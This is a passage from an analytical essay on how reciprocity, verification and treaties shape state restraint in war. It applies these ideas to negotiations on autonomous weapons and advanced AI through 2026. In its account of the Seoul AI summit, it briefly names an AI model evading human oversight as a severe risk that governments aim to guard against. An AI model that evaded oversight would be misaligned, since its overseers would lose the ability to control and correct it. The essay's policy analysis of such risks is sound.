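| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9 | 6 rounds |
| Less patient governments (d = 0.8) | 3 rounds |
| Very patient governments (d = 0.99) | 68 rounds |
| A bigger prize for cheating (T = 9) | 2 rounds |
| A much worse outcome if both cheat (P = −5) | 15 rounds |

The last row resembles gas warfare between great powers whose cities were poorly protected. The no-first-use reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol put the threat of retaliation into legal form.

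Verification matters because it shortens k, even though it does not change governments' patience or the gain from cheating. If intelligence agencies would need ten rounds to notice a secret programme and inspectors would need four, two governments that would break the agreement without inspectors would keep it with them, without trusting each other any more. Inspectors do not have to be certain of catching a cheater. In the first example, restraint holds if they have a fixed chance of at least one in nine each round. The British trial inspections had a one-in-five chance of finding a single illegal zone, which would be enough if inspectors returned every round.

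The delay also includes the time the victim needs to respond. If a state takes four rounds to discover a violation and three more to rebuild the weapons it gave up, the delay is seven rounds, one round over the limit. This is a good argument for the "security stock" of gas that the United States and France once wanted to keep, although allowing such stocks would mean that every state still had gas.

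### A lead that the victim cannot answer

The formula assumes that retaliation still hurts the cheater when it comes. Suppose instead that after m rounds of cheating, the cheater is so far ahead that nothing its rival does can affect it. If the rival retaliates within m rounds, the calculation above applies. If it retaliates later, the cheater gets T in every round, which is worth T/(1 − d). Because T is larger than R, this is more than R/(1 − d) for any value of d.

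Patience makes this worse, because a more patient government has more to gain from a permanent lead. With d = 0.9, the lead is worth 50 and complying is worth 30. With d = 0.99, the lead is worth 500 and complying is worth 300. In the ordinary game, patience gives a government more to fear from retaliation.

The main worry about applying reciprocity to advanced AI is that a cheater's lead could become permanent. If a secretly trained model could speed up the research that produces the next one, its owner might pull further ahead every month, or become able to disable a rival's projects. It is uncertain whether AI leads would grow this way. If rivals could copy each advance fairly soon, the lead would never become permanent and the ordinary formula would apply. But a government that thinks a permanent lead is possible has a reason to cheat and to suspect that others will. An agreement can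 reduce this risk by detecting violations sooner or by making the lead slower to build, for example by capping the computers a cheater could start with.

The model leaves out mistakes. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each round that one side takes an accident or a soldier's private crime for government policy. If it then retaliates for good, restraint will have collapsed by round 35 in about half of all cases. Real governments need to tell deliberate violations from accidents, and the largest statistical study of the laws of war centres on this problem.

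### Morrow's data on twentieth-century wars

The political scientist James Morrow sees a treaty as a public statement of what enemies can expect from each other. By ratifying it, a state signals that it will keep the rules if its enemy does, and the threat of retaliation in kind gives both sides a reason to comply. Morrow tests this on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), an early draft of his 2014 book.

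Morrow and his main assistant, Hyeran Jo, divided each war into pairs of enemies. The First World War gives 44 possible pairs, from 11 Allies and 4 Central Powers. They dropped pairs that never fought, such as the United States and Bulgaria, and merged armies under one command, such as the Portuguese and the British. Then they graded each side's violations against the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, gas and bombing, by how serious they were and how often they happened. They combined the grades into four levels, from full compliance to noncompliance.

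The data contain 947 scores based on evidence, excluding declarations of war. Of these, 41% are full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% noncompliance. Historians know little about some of these wars, so where there was no record of an army's conduct, Morrow assumed it had committed the occasional crimes that even disciplined armies commit. He dropped cases in which he had to assume this about both sides.

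Enemies tended to comply with the laws of war to a similar degree. Morrow reports that their compliance differed by no more than one level in over 90% of comparisons, but about 78% would be that close by chance, because there are only four levels and most scores are in the top two. Exact matches are better evidence, making up 54% of comparisons when chance would produce about 33%.

Two enemies may also behave alike because they are fighting the same brutal war, without either reacting to the other. Morrow's scores cover whole wars, so they don't record which side broke a rule first, but he also collected the dates of first violations. About 15% of armies had broken the rules on a given subject within a month of the war's start, and over 40% within a year. Once the enemy had broken a rule, the chance that a side would break it too within five days was about five in six. Morrow admits that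 this does not prove retaliation, since both armies may have started committing crimes in the same battle. If most of these second violations were retaliation, k was a matter of days on the battlefield, whereas Syria's undeclared bombs stayed hidden for more than a decade.

### What joint ratification changed

The raw figures show hardly any benefit from ratification. Where both enemies had ratified the latest treaty on a subject, 42% of scores were full compliance, compared with 39% elsewhere. A larger effect appears only when Morrow holds constant the subject, the type of government, the balance of power and the intensity of the war. Joint ratification then makes each side's response to the other's conduct 28% to 162% stronger. It also makes full compliance somewhat more likely, though Morrow calls this deterrent effect "not strong". A treaty that both sides have ratified therefore seems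 to discourage the first violation and to make the response harsher when one happens.

One of Morrow's simpler comparisons makes treaties look more effective than it should. On gas, armistices, war at sea and bombing, neither side broke the rules in 57% of the pairs in which both had ratified, but in only 37% of the pairs in which neither had. The unratified pairs include all 80 pairs on bombing, because there was no bombing treaty to ratify, and only 20 of those 80 had no violations. Without bombing, 24 of the remaining 39 unratified pairs had no violations, or 62%, slightly more than the 57% for ratified pairs. The case for joint ratification therefore depends on the more complicated analysis, which is harder for readers to check.

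*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) found that democracies complied more with treaties they had ratified, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, and their bombing campaigns account for only about a third of the gap. Morrow concludes that democracies respond to legal commitments more than to general moral norms. This weakens the case for an AI agreement with China that relies on signatures alone. But Morrow also found that joint ratification strengthened reciprocity just as much for governments that were not democracies.

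### Which rules armies kept

Compliance depended on the subject of a rule as much as on anything else in the data. The table gives Morrow's counts in his order, from best kept to worst.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | Neither side broke the rules | Who could break them alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 77% | Nobody without weapons from high command |
| Armistices and ceasefires | 34 | 38% | Local commanders |
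| War at sea | 50 | 24% | Ship captains |
| Bombing | 80 | 25% | Pilots |
| Cultural property | 33 | 3% | Any soldier |
| The wounded | 59 | 3% | Any soldier |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 7% | Any soldier |
| Civilians | 90 | 2% | Any soldier |

Morrow explains the order by the last column. When any private can shoot a prisoner, the enemy cannot easily tell a crime from a policy, so it retaliates even against governments that were trying to comply, and restraint breaks down. A gas attack needs orders from above, which leaves little doubt about who is responsible. Civilians also cannot retaliate against the soldiers who harm them.

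Some of the contrast comes from how Morrow filled gaps in his data. Where one army's treatment of civilians is unknown, he assumed a few killings, but where there was no report of gas, he assumed nobody used it, since others have investigated gas allegations thoroughly. He got similar patterns when he dropped the assumed scores. A more serious objection is that governments chose most of the worst conduct, though indiscipline may explain how restraint breaks down. In Morrow's data, when soldiers broke rules on their own, their side's compliance was still high in 67% of cases, while violations ordered by governments brought it down to low or worse in 57%.

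A state that found an illegal AI training run abroad would similarly have to work out whether the foreign government had ordered the run or a company had acted alone. An agreement that makes each government responsible for its companies would remove some of that doubt.

Morrow also expected a government that saw an advantage in breaking a rule to do so early, which fits his finding that the daily risk of a first violation halves within a month. He judged that in 11 of 17 cases of surprisingly early serious violations, the violator would come out ahead even if the victim retaliated. Italy bombed Ethiopia, which had hardly any aircraft. Germany bombed Soviet cities after destroying much of the Soviet air force in the first days of its invasion, so the Soviet Union could not respond in kind for years. Morrow made these judgements himself, knowing what his theory predicted. The German case is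 still a useful warning, because the attack that broke the rules also removed the means of retaliation.

### The killing of civilians

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examines only whether treaties saved civilians. It estimates how many civilians each side killed on purpose in the wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer than states that had not. This was also true of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had joined.

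Strategy predicted the killing much better. States killed more civilians when they fought wars of attrition or against guerrillas, when they wanted to conquer territory or had other expansive aims, and in long wars. The study's explanation is that governments attack civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. The results held when the researchers left out the world wars or military occupations.

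This does not contradict Morrow as much as it seems to. He also found that the rules on civilians were the worst kept, and he measured all kinds of mistreatment across eight areas of the laws of war, whereas Valentino and colleagues counted only deaths of civilians, the area where reciprocity works worst. The two studies do disagree about democracies, at least on the treatment of civilians. Measurement also matters. Valentino and colleagues note that some of their findings differ from those of Alexander Downes, who recorded only whether a state had victimized civilians and left out states that lacked the means to do so.

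### Why the record of signatories can mislead

Any comparison of states inside and outside a treaty has a selection problem. Suppose that 40 governments would never shoot prisoners and another 40 often would, and that only the first 40 ratify a ban. The parties will have a far better record than the others, yet the treaty will have changed nothing. The bias can also run the other way. Chilton and Linos's *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* describes the theory that some leaders ratify treaties for the publicity without intending to comply. A few such leaders could hide a treaty's real effect on the other parties.

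Researchers can compare similar states, but they cannot measure a government's private intentions. In 2005, political scientists debated this problem in the case of an international rule against currency restrictions. Jana von Stein argued that the states that accepted the rule were mostly those already likely to keep it. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that accepting the rule still had an effect on states' behavior when they matched similar states.

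The treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to separate the effect of ratifying a treaty from a government's other motives. About 4% of captured Western soldiers died in German camps, compared with 57% of Soviet ones. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the convention on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not, which fits Morrow's theory. But the Nazi government also despised Slavs and wanted their land, so it had reasons to starve Soviet prisoners whether or not the Soviet Union had ratified the convention.

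Selection is less of a problem for Morrow than for people who think treaties change what governments want, because in his theory ratification is useful precisely when it reveals intentions. Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, points out that pushing reluctant states to join would then be a mistake, since other states would learn nothing from their ratification. Syria's case supports this, as it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat and soon broke it. But Syria also lost its declared stockpile, so even an insincere signature can be worth having. Chilton adds that the 1949 Conventions now bind every state, so ratification no longer distinguishes between governments, and that most wars today are civil wars, which the data exclude.

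### What voters make of an enemy's breach

Researchers cannot assign treaties to states at random, which creates a selection problem. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups of people different versions of a story and comparing their answers, though they measure opinions rather than conduct.

Humanitarian law is supposed to bind a state even when its enemy breaks it. A state may normally suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for rules that protect people in humanitarian treaties. Lawyers still disagree about how far practice follows this. The legal scholar Sean Watts argued in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) that reciprocity strongly influences how states apply the law, both in deciding who is bound by it and when they may stop applying it.

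Americans seem to see reciprocity much as Watts does. Chu's *A Clash of Norms?* (2019) found that their support for treating prisoners humanely depended on how the enemy behaved. The effect was largest among those who believed the law required the United States to treat prisoners well. They apparently understood the law as a deal, so knowing about it made them more willing to respond in kind. Chu suggests that earlier experiments missed the effect because their control groups were told nothing about the enemy and could imagine its conduct freely. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* had found only "qualified support" for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the same in return.

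Telling people about the law usually makes them somewhat more supportive of it. In Wallace's American experiment, reported in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013), people who learned that torture would break the country's commitments were about 6 points less likely to support it. Chilton and Linos put the effect in American studies at 4 to 20 points, but report mixed results abroad and some backlash where international law is a partisan issue. They mention Israel and Turkey as places where it is highly politicised. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen argue in *Breaking Bad* that the questions in such experiments can prime Americans to accept war crimes.

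Public opinion could matter most for rules that reciprocity cannot enforce. If one state tortures its own dissidents, another cannot sensibly punish it by torturing its own. Reciprocity would also fail to enforce a rule against using AI to spy on one's own citizens. It could help enforce a limit on training AI models, because a state could answer a breach by resuming its own training. Where reciprocity fails, people in other countries can supply some of the missing pressure. In *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, Lupu and Wallace (2024) ran experiments in France, Britain and the United States. Average approval of foreign governments and rebels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.35–0.40 to 0.55–0.60 when people read that these groups obeyed the laws of war. Support for sending troops to help them stayed fairly low, however, so this pressure is probably weaker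 than an enemy's threat to retaliate.

### Counting treaties

If detection matters as much as the model implies, one would like to know how often governments agree to it. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

1. An independent body can check what states do.
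2. States report on themselves, and nobody checks the reports.
3. States can raise concerns, but there is no binding procedure.
4. There is no oversight.

The lowest level was the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues did this analysis at a two-day research event, using a database at Uppsala University. They conclude that verification depends on both sides trusting each other at a time when both feel highly vulnerable, and that the opportunity for this has passed.

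The decline is real, but a count cannot establish the explanation given for it. A peak in the 1990s could reflect growing trust after the Cold War, but it could also reflect the large number of weapons left to dismantle. The model suggests that inspection is most useful to governments that do not trust each other, provided they will accept it.

A count also gives every agreement the same weight, so the Chemical Weapons Convention counts as much as a pact between two neighbours. The trend in new verified agreements leaves out continuing work under older treaties, such as the OPCW's yearly inspections. Governments can still monitor agreements that have no inspectors. Since the 1960s they have used satellites to count each other's missiles. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, under which the United States and Russia cut their deployed warheads, had no inspectors, but both sides could rely on inspections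 under an earlier treaty until 2009. In 1817 Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes, where each could see the other's ships, and that agreement has lasted two centuries without inspectors.

Most importantly, the database leaves out talks that failed over inspection, such as those on biological weapons in 2001.

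## What the talks on AI have produced so far

A count of finished agreements also leaves out ongoing talks, and the longest-running talks on AI are about weapons. Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols each ban or restrict a particular kind of weapon. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus and have rarely agreed to give up anything their armies wanted. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute points out that the outright bans mostly cover weapons in which states had shown no military interest, such as lasers that blind people permanently. The parties banned those lasers in 1995, and their latest protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003.

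### The draft and its key phrase

After three years of informal meetings, the parties handed the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven short principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. At a review conference in 2021, the parties could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

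In 2023 the parties found a way to keep drafting despite that disagreement. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or guidelines, so governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted nothing binding could work on the same draft.

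The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", as the chemical weapons negotiators had done. The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. It prohibits using such a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects. It also repeats the Martens Clause of 1899.

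Negotiators found it hardest to agree on wording for what people must do once the machine is running. Campaigners had argued since 2013 for "meaningful human control", which the ICRC still demands. The American military's rule, from 2012, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Suppose an officer sends out a drone that will look for tanks for six hours and attack any it finds. Under the American rule, the officer may have exercised enough judgement at launch, but a campaigner would say that nobody controls the drone in the fifth hour. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines the two sides' terms, and "context-appropriate" lets each army decide how much control a given context needs. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes delegates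 still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

The phrase "context-appropriate" gets most of its content from the list of measures under it. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission and that somebody can switch it off in time. An officer can follow this list without knowing what "context-appropriate" means, much as a bomber crew can follow Article 57 of Protocol I without a definition of "excessive". However, the measures are worded as things states "should" do, and the list contains no numbers.

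The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. By then more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, up from 42 a year earlier. Reaching consensus required concessions on safeguards that the ICRC had sought. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had asked delegates to keep the requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable and explainable. It had also asked them to restore a limit from earlier drafts that allowed these weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Without that limit, a weapon might strike a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but has since returned to civilian use.

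Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how the United States and Russia weakened the report. It lost its references to ethics, to design and development, and to predictability and explainability. It also now refers to the laws of war instead of "international law", which leaves out human rights. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate accepted the phrase about judgement and control but stated for the record that it set no new legal standard.

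Even the definition became less certain as the talks moved toward consensus. Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" for components that the weapon needs to work. The final report refers to components "operating together". The chair said that the new wording meant the same thing and avoided a term that delegations understood differently. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. In a modern network, any of several sensors may supply the data for a given attack, so a radar merely able to feed data to an autonomous weapon might now count as part of one. States would then have to review the radar's legality as they do for weapons, and Sari cannot tell whether the delegates intended that.

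### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference of 16–21 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the draft. Magnus Løvold covered the competing mandates in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) and the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He works for the pro-treaty fund Lex International, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and Jurist report the same result.

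| When | Proposed task | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|
| October | 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027 | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama; about a dozen states at the conference |
| 23 October | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", finished by 2028 | Elmer Schialer of Peru, the committee's chair; a clear majority early in the week |
| Thursday 19 November | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" | Opponents of a treaty, led by the United States and Russia |
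| Saturday, 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The pro-treaty majority, as a concession; Russia refused |
| Saturday, before 5:00 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Adopted by consensus |

Between the second and fourth of these texts, the delegates tried a "framework protocol", although Løvold remarks that nobody seemed to know what one was. Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The second phrase meant banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest, an idea on which, according to Bruun, states had been converging for years.

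The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write its instrument, and the parties will decide whether it is legally binding only after that. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", and the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. The best evidence for this view is that Russia and the United States have now agreed to produce a whole instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only its elements. But the group had already spent three years on those elements, and the parties have again put off deciding the instrument's legal force, as they did in 2023.

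Accounts differ on how to divide the blame between Russia and the United States. Løvold's headline names both. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The Americans suggested taking five years to settle a mandate. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), Le Poidevin of Reuters reports that the American position had hardened over six months and that the United States had formally approached at least six governments for support. Russia may therefore have spared the United States from having to use its own veto.

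### Culture or military interest

Moral traditions don't seem to explain the quarrel. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to ask the CCW to start negotiating. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, which have no religion or political system in common. Four of them have nuclear weapons, and Belarus hosts Russian ones.

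The evidence that Catholicism explains support for a quick treaty is mixed. Six of the seven states that led the push are historically Catholic, and Pope Leo XIV has campaigned for binding rules. But the 163 included governments of every religious tradition, and Pakistan, a Muslim state, told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on the mandate. Poland, a Catholic country, has left the treaty banning landmines.

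Military interest predicts which countries oppose a treaty much better than culture does. Turkey and India supported the American preference for guidelines, and South Korea, Japan and Britain also preferred a non-binding text. All of them build advanced weapons, and most have a dangerous neighbour. British voters seem to disagree with their government. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the risks of AI, 94% of British respondents wanted a treaty. Brazil is an even better test, because its culture did not change between the two campaigns. It made cluster munitions and never joined the ban on them, yet it was among the leaders in calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

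Self-interest explains the supporters' positions less well. Ukraine's army depends on drones as much as any in the world, and China is one of the largest developers of military AI, yet both were open to a new protocol, as was Iran. China may have risked little, because its 2022 working paper defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban on them would hardly affect any real weapon. Among other things, the machine had to be impossible to stop once started. A state also risks little by supporting a treaty that another state is sure to block, as may have been true of the American inspection proposal of 1984. Some states' positions are hard to establish. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists France and Germany among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but the same outlet's November report describes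 them as preferring a non-binding agreement.

Government positions also change faster than cultures or armies do. In 2023 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and India voted against it. That resolution only asked for a report on states' views, so it was easier to support. Even so, the change of government in Washington probably explains more of the shift in the American position than American moral tradition does.

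### Treaties without the objectors

In its statement *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute called for taking the issue elsewhere. Campaigners have twice before taken an issue elsewhere after the CCW disappointed them.

In May 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to limits on anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a treaty. Austria wrote the draft. The final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. When the other governments refused, it announced that it would not sign. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

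Norway copied the method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006. Eighteen months later, 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin. No state had a veto, but the states still accommodated producers that had taken part. The ban exempts munitions with fewer than ten small bombs if each bomb is heavy enough, finds a single target on its own and can self-destruct. France, Germany and Sweden made weapons of this kind. In 2008 the delegates saw the exemption as a way to leave fewer duds in the fields, though exempting weapons that find their own targets looks odd now.

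The two bans have changed how their members behave. Parties to the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by the end of 2023 the parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell by more than half in the mine treaty's first fifteen years, but have risen since with the wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas belong to neither treaty, though the stigma attached to these weapons has influenced some of them. For years American governments restricted their own use of anti-personnel mines to Korea, but in 2024 the United States sent such mines to Ukraine.

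Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban treaty, citing the Russian threat. Al-Monitor (2026) lists these withdrawals among the difficulties facing the talks on autonomous weapons. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the mine ban treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state leave during a war.

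Neither treaty allows reservations. In 1949 the Soviet Union and the United States could each reject one article and keep the rest, but Finland could not stay in the mine ban with an exception for its eastern border. This strictness, which also kept the United States out in 1997, turned a dispute about one border into a complete withdrawal. Under an autonomous weapons treaty without Russia, the same neighbours would have to give up a weapon that Russia kept. If states expect reciprocity, many would refuse or later leave, unless the treaty released them from the ban when they fought a state that had not joined, as some reservations to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did.

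States can also get round a veto by going to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, then joined in 2020. Russia has never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have more than 154 votes but no finished text, and the resolution they passed in October sent the matter back to the CCW, where one state can block it.

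A treaty without the main military powers might still be useful. It could discourage exports, influence what banks and manufacturers are willing to do, and give a later American or Russian government something to join. The argument for staying in the CCW is that Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel are all parties to it. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, pressed for compromise on the last day, saying that the delegates could not leave "with empty hands". Egypt, which signed the CCW but never ratified it, protested loudly that day against the exclusion of states that are not parties.

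### Declarations on military AI

Governments can also avoid a veto by promising less. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. About sixty governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. At the summit, the United States launched its own political declaration on military AI and autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024, not including China, Russia or India. The first version included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, which was left out of the final version nine months later.

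*International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) counts at least seven initiatives on military AI alone and finds little agreement beyond the view that existing law applies. It also cites the criticism that neither REAIM's call to action nor the American declaration defines "responsible" AI. Sweijs and Romansky think a norm spreads when key states find it acceptable, others can check whether those states follow it, and somebody can enforce it. The declarations were written to meet the first condition and do little to meet the other two.

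Governments have not consistently endorsed even voluntary principles. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 governments endorsed the text, and the United States and China were not among them. The principles were still voluntary, so fear of being bound cannot be the whole explanation. Both governments may have wanted to avoid giving rivals or campaigners a text to quote against them.

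### The AI summits

Talks on advanced AI in general began at a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each summit since has produced a text for governments to sign.

| Summit | Who signed | Who declined |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Nobody who attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China |
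| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No major AI power |

The signatories of the Bletchley declaration recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anybody intended it. They were much vaguer about what they would do, promising mainly to cooperate on research and keep meeting. The declaration also mentions development and access. Governments could therefore sign it whether they feared terrorists with AI-designed germs or mostly feared that safety would become an excuse for keeping poorer countries out of the industry.

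The ministers in Seoul went further and named abilities that would make a model a severe risk, such as giving a terrorist real help with chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight. They also agreed to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign in Seoul. Its reasons are not public. The more demanding wording may not have been the main one, since the summit's hosts, South Korea and Britain, are both American allies.

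In Paris the subject widened to jobs, energy use, culture and inclusion, and the text contained little about catastrophic risk. This brought in roughly twice as many countries, but the United States and Britain, two of the most important, did not sign. Vice-President J. D. Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint, that the statement gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

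The New Delhi declaration is voluntary by its own terms and focuses on access to AI, skills and economic growth. It leaves security largely to voluntary measures by industry. Almost every government could sign it, including the two that had refused to sign in Paris.

Vague wording seems to have attracted signatures, though the table exaggerates the effect. Britain invited fewer than thirty countries to Bletchley, while France and India invited many more, so the later totals would have been higher whatever the text contained. Governments had also changed. Joe Biden's administration signed the texts of 2023 and 2024, and Donald Trump's refused one vague text and accepted another within a year. Apart from the meetings themselves, the most useful result from Bletchley was an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,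 with experts nominated by some thirty governments. Companies made the most specific promise. In Seoul, sixteen of them, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, committed to publish risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below those thresholds.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the two leaders

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI without a vote. One is a panel of forty scientific experts, which may assess evidence but not recommend policies, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly limited both to non-military AI. This excluded the most divisive subject, much as the ICRC had taken bombing off the agenda before 1949. The consensus had ended by February 2026, when 117 states voted to appoint the experts and the United States and Paraguay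 voted against.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Assembly's resolution provides for a summary by the two chairs, so governments had no text to sign or refuse. A week earlier, Konstantinos Komaitis, a specialist in internet policy, argued in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) that nobody should expect consensus from it. He wrote that countries will not settle on one model of regulation and should aim for national rules that are compatible enough to allow trade and joint research. He also warned against leaving out security, because governments would then discuss it elsewhere.

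American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest sentence that any of these talks has produced, and two rivals agreed on it without a conference. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and each had good reason to want the other's promise. The statement also covers only the decision itself, so a president might make that decision and still rely on an AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles.

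Two years later, in the week of the Geneva review conference, American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. The American delegation in Geneva was still resisting binding rules on the subject.

### Agreeing on practice without shared reasons

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and other British-based and Chinese researchers made the general case for this sort of agreement. They argue that misunderstanding and mistrust between cultures hinder cooperation more than real conflicts of value do. Western and Chinese statements of AI principles, for instance, use much of the same language. Countries whose values do conflict can still cooperate, because they don't need the same standards in every area and people can often agree on a practical measure while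 disagreeing about the theory behind it. Their modest suggestions include translating key documents, holding conferences on both continents and exchanging researchers.

The record of the talks supports half of the 2020 argument. Differences of value have mattered little, since neither the states that opposed a weapons treaty nor those that declined a summit text formed a cultural group. But misunderstanding does not explain much either. Russia's delegates objected to the word "negotiate" because they understood what it meant. The 2020 argument concentrates on culture and mostly leaves out interests, which mattered most in Geneva. Translation and exchanges would help more with technical cooperation, for example on how to test a model, where the parties want the same result but use different terms.

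In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Stix and Maas explicitly apply Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreements to AI. They address a dispute between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about the long-term dangers of far more capable systems. Stix and Maas propose that the two camps work together on policies both support, such as protecting the integrity of public debate, without settling their deeper disagreement. They concede that such agreements can be brittle when circumstances change. These researchers mostly share an interest in making AI go well and can drop a joint project without much danger. Rival governments cannot assume either of those things, so extending the proposal to a treaty would be much harder, and Stix and Maas don't claim to have done so.

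Critics usually object that broad principles bind nobody. Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) warns that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement about what they require. Medicine put its principles into practice with the help of professional duties, a long shared history and ways to punish doctors, but AI development has few of these. Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2023) calls such principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is a good example of what Mittelstadt describes, because Turkey accepted the phrase on the understanding that it changed nothing.

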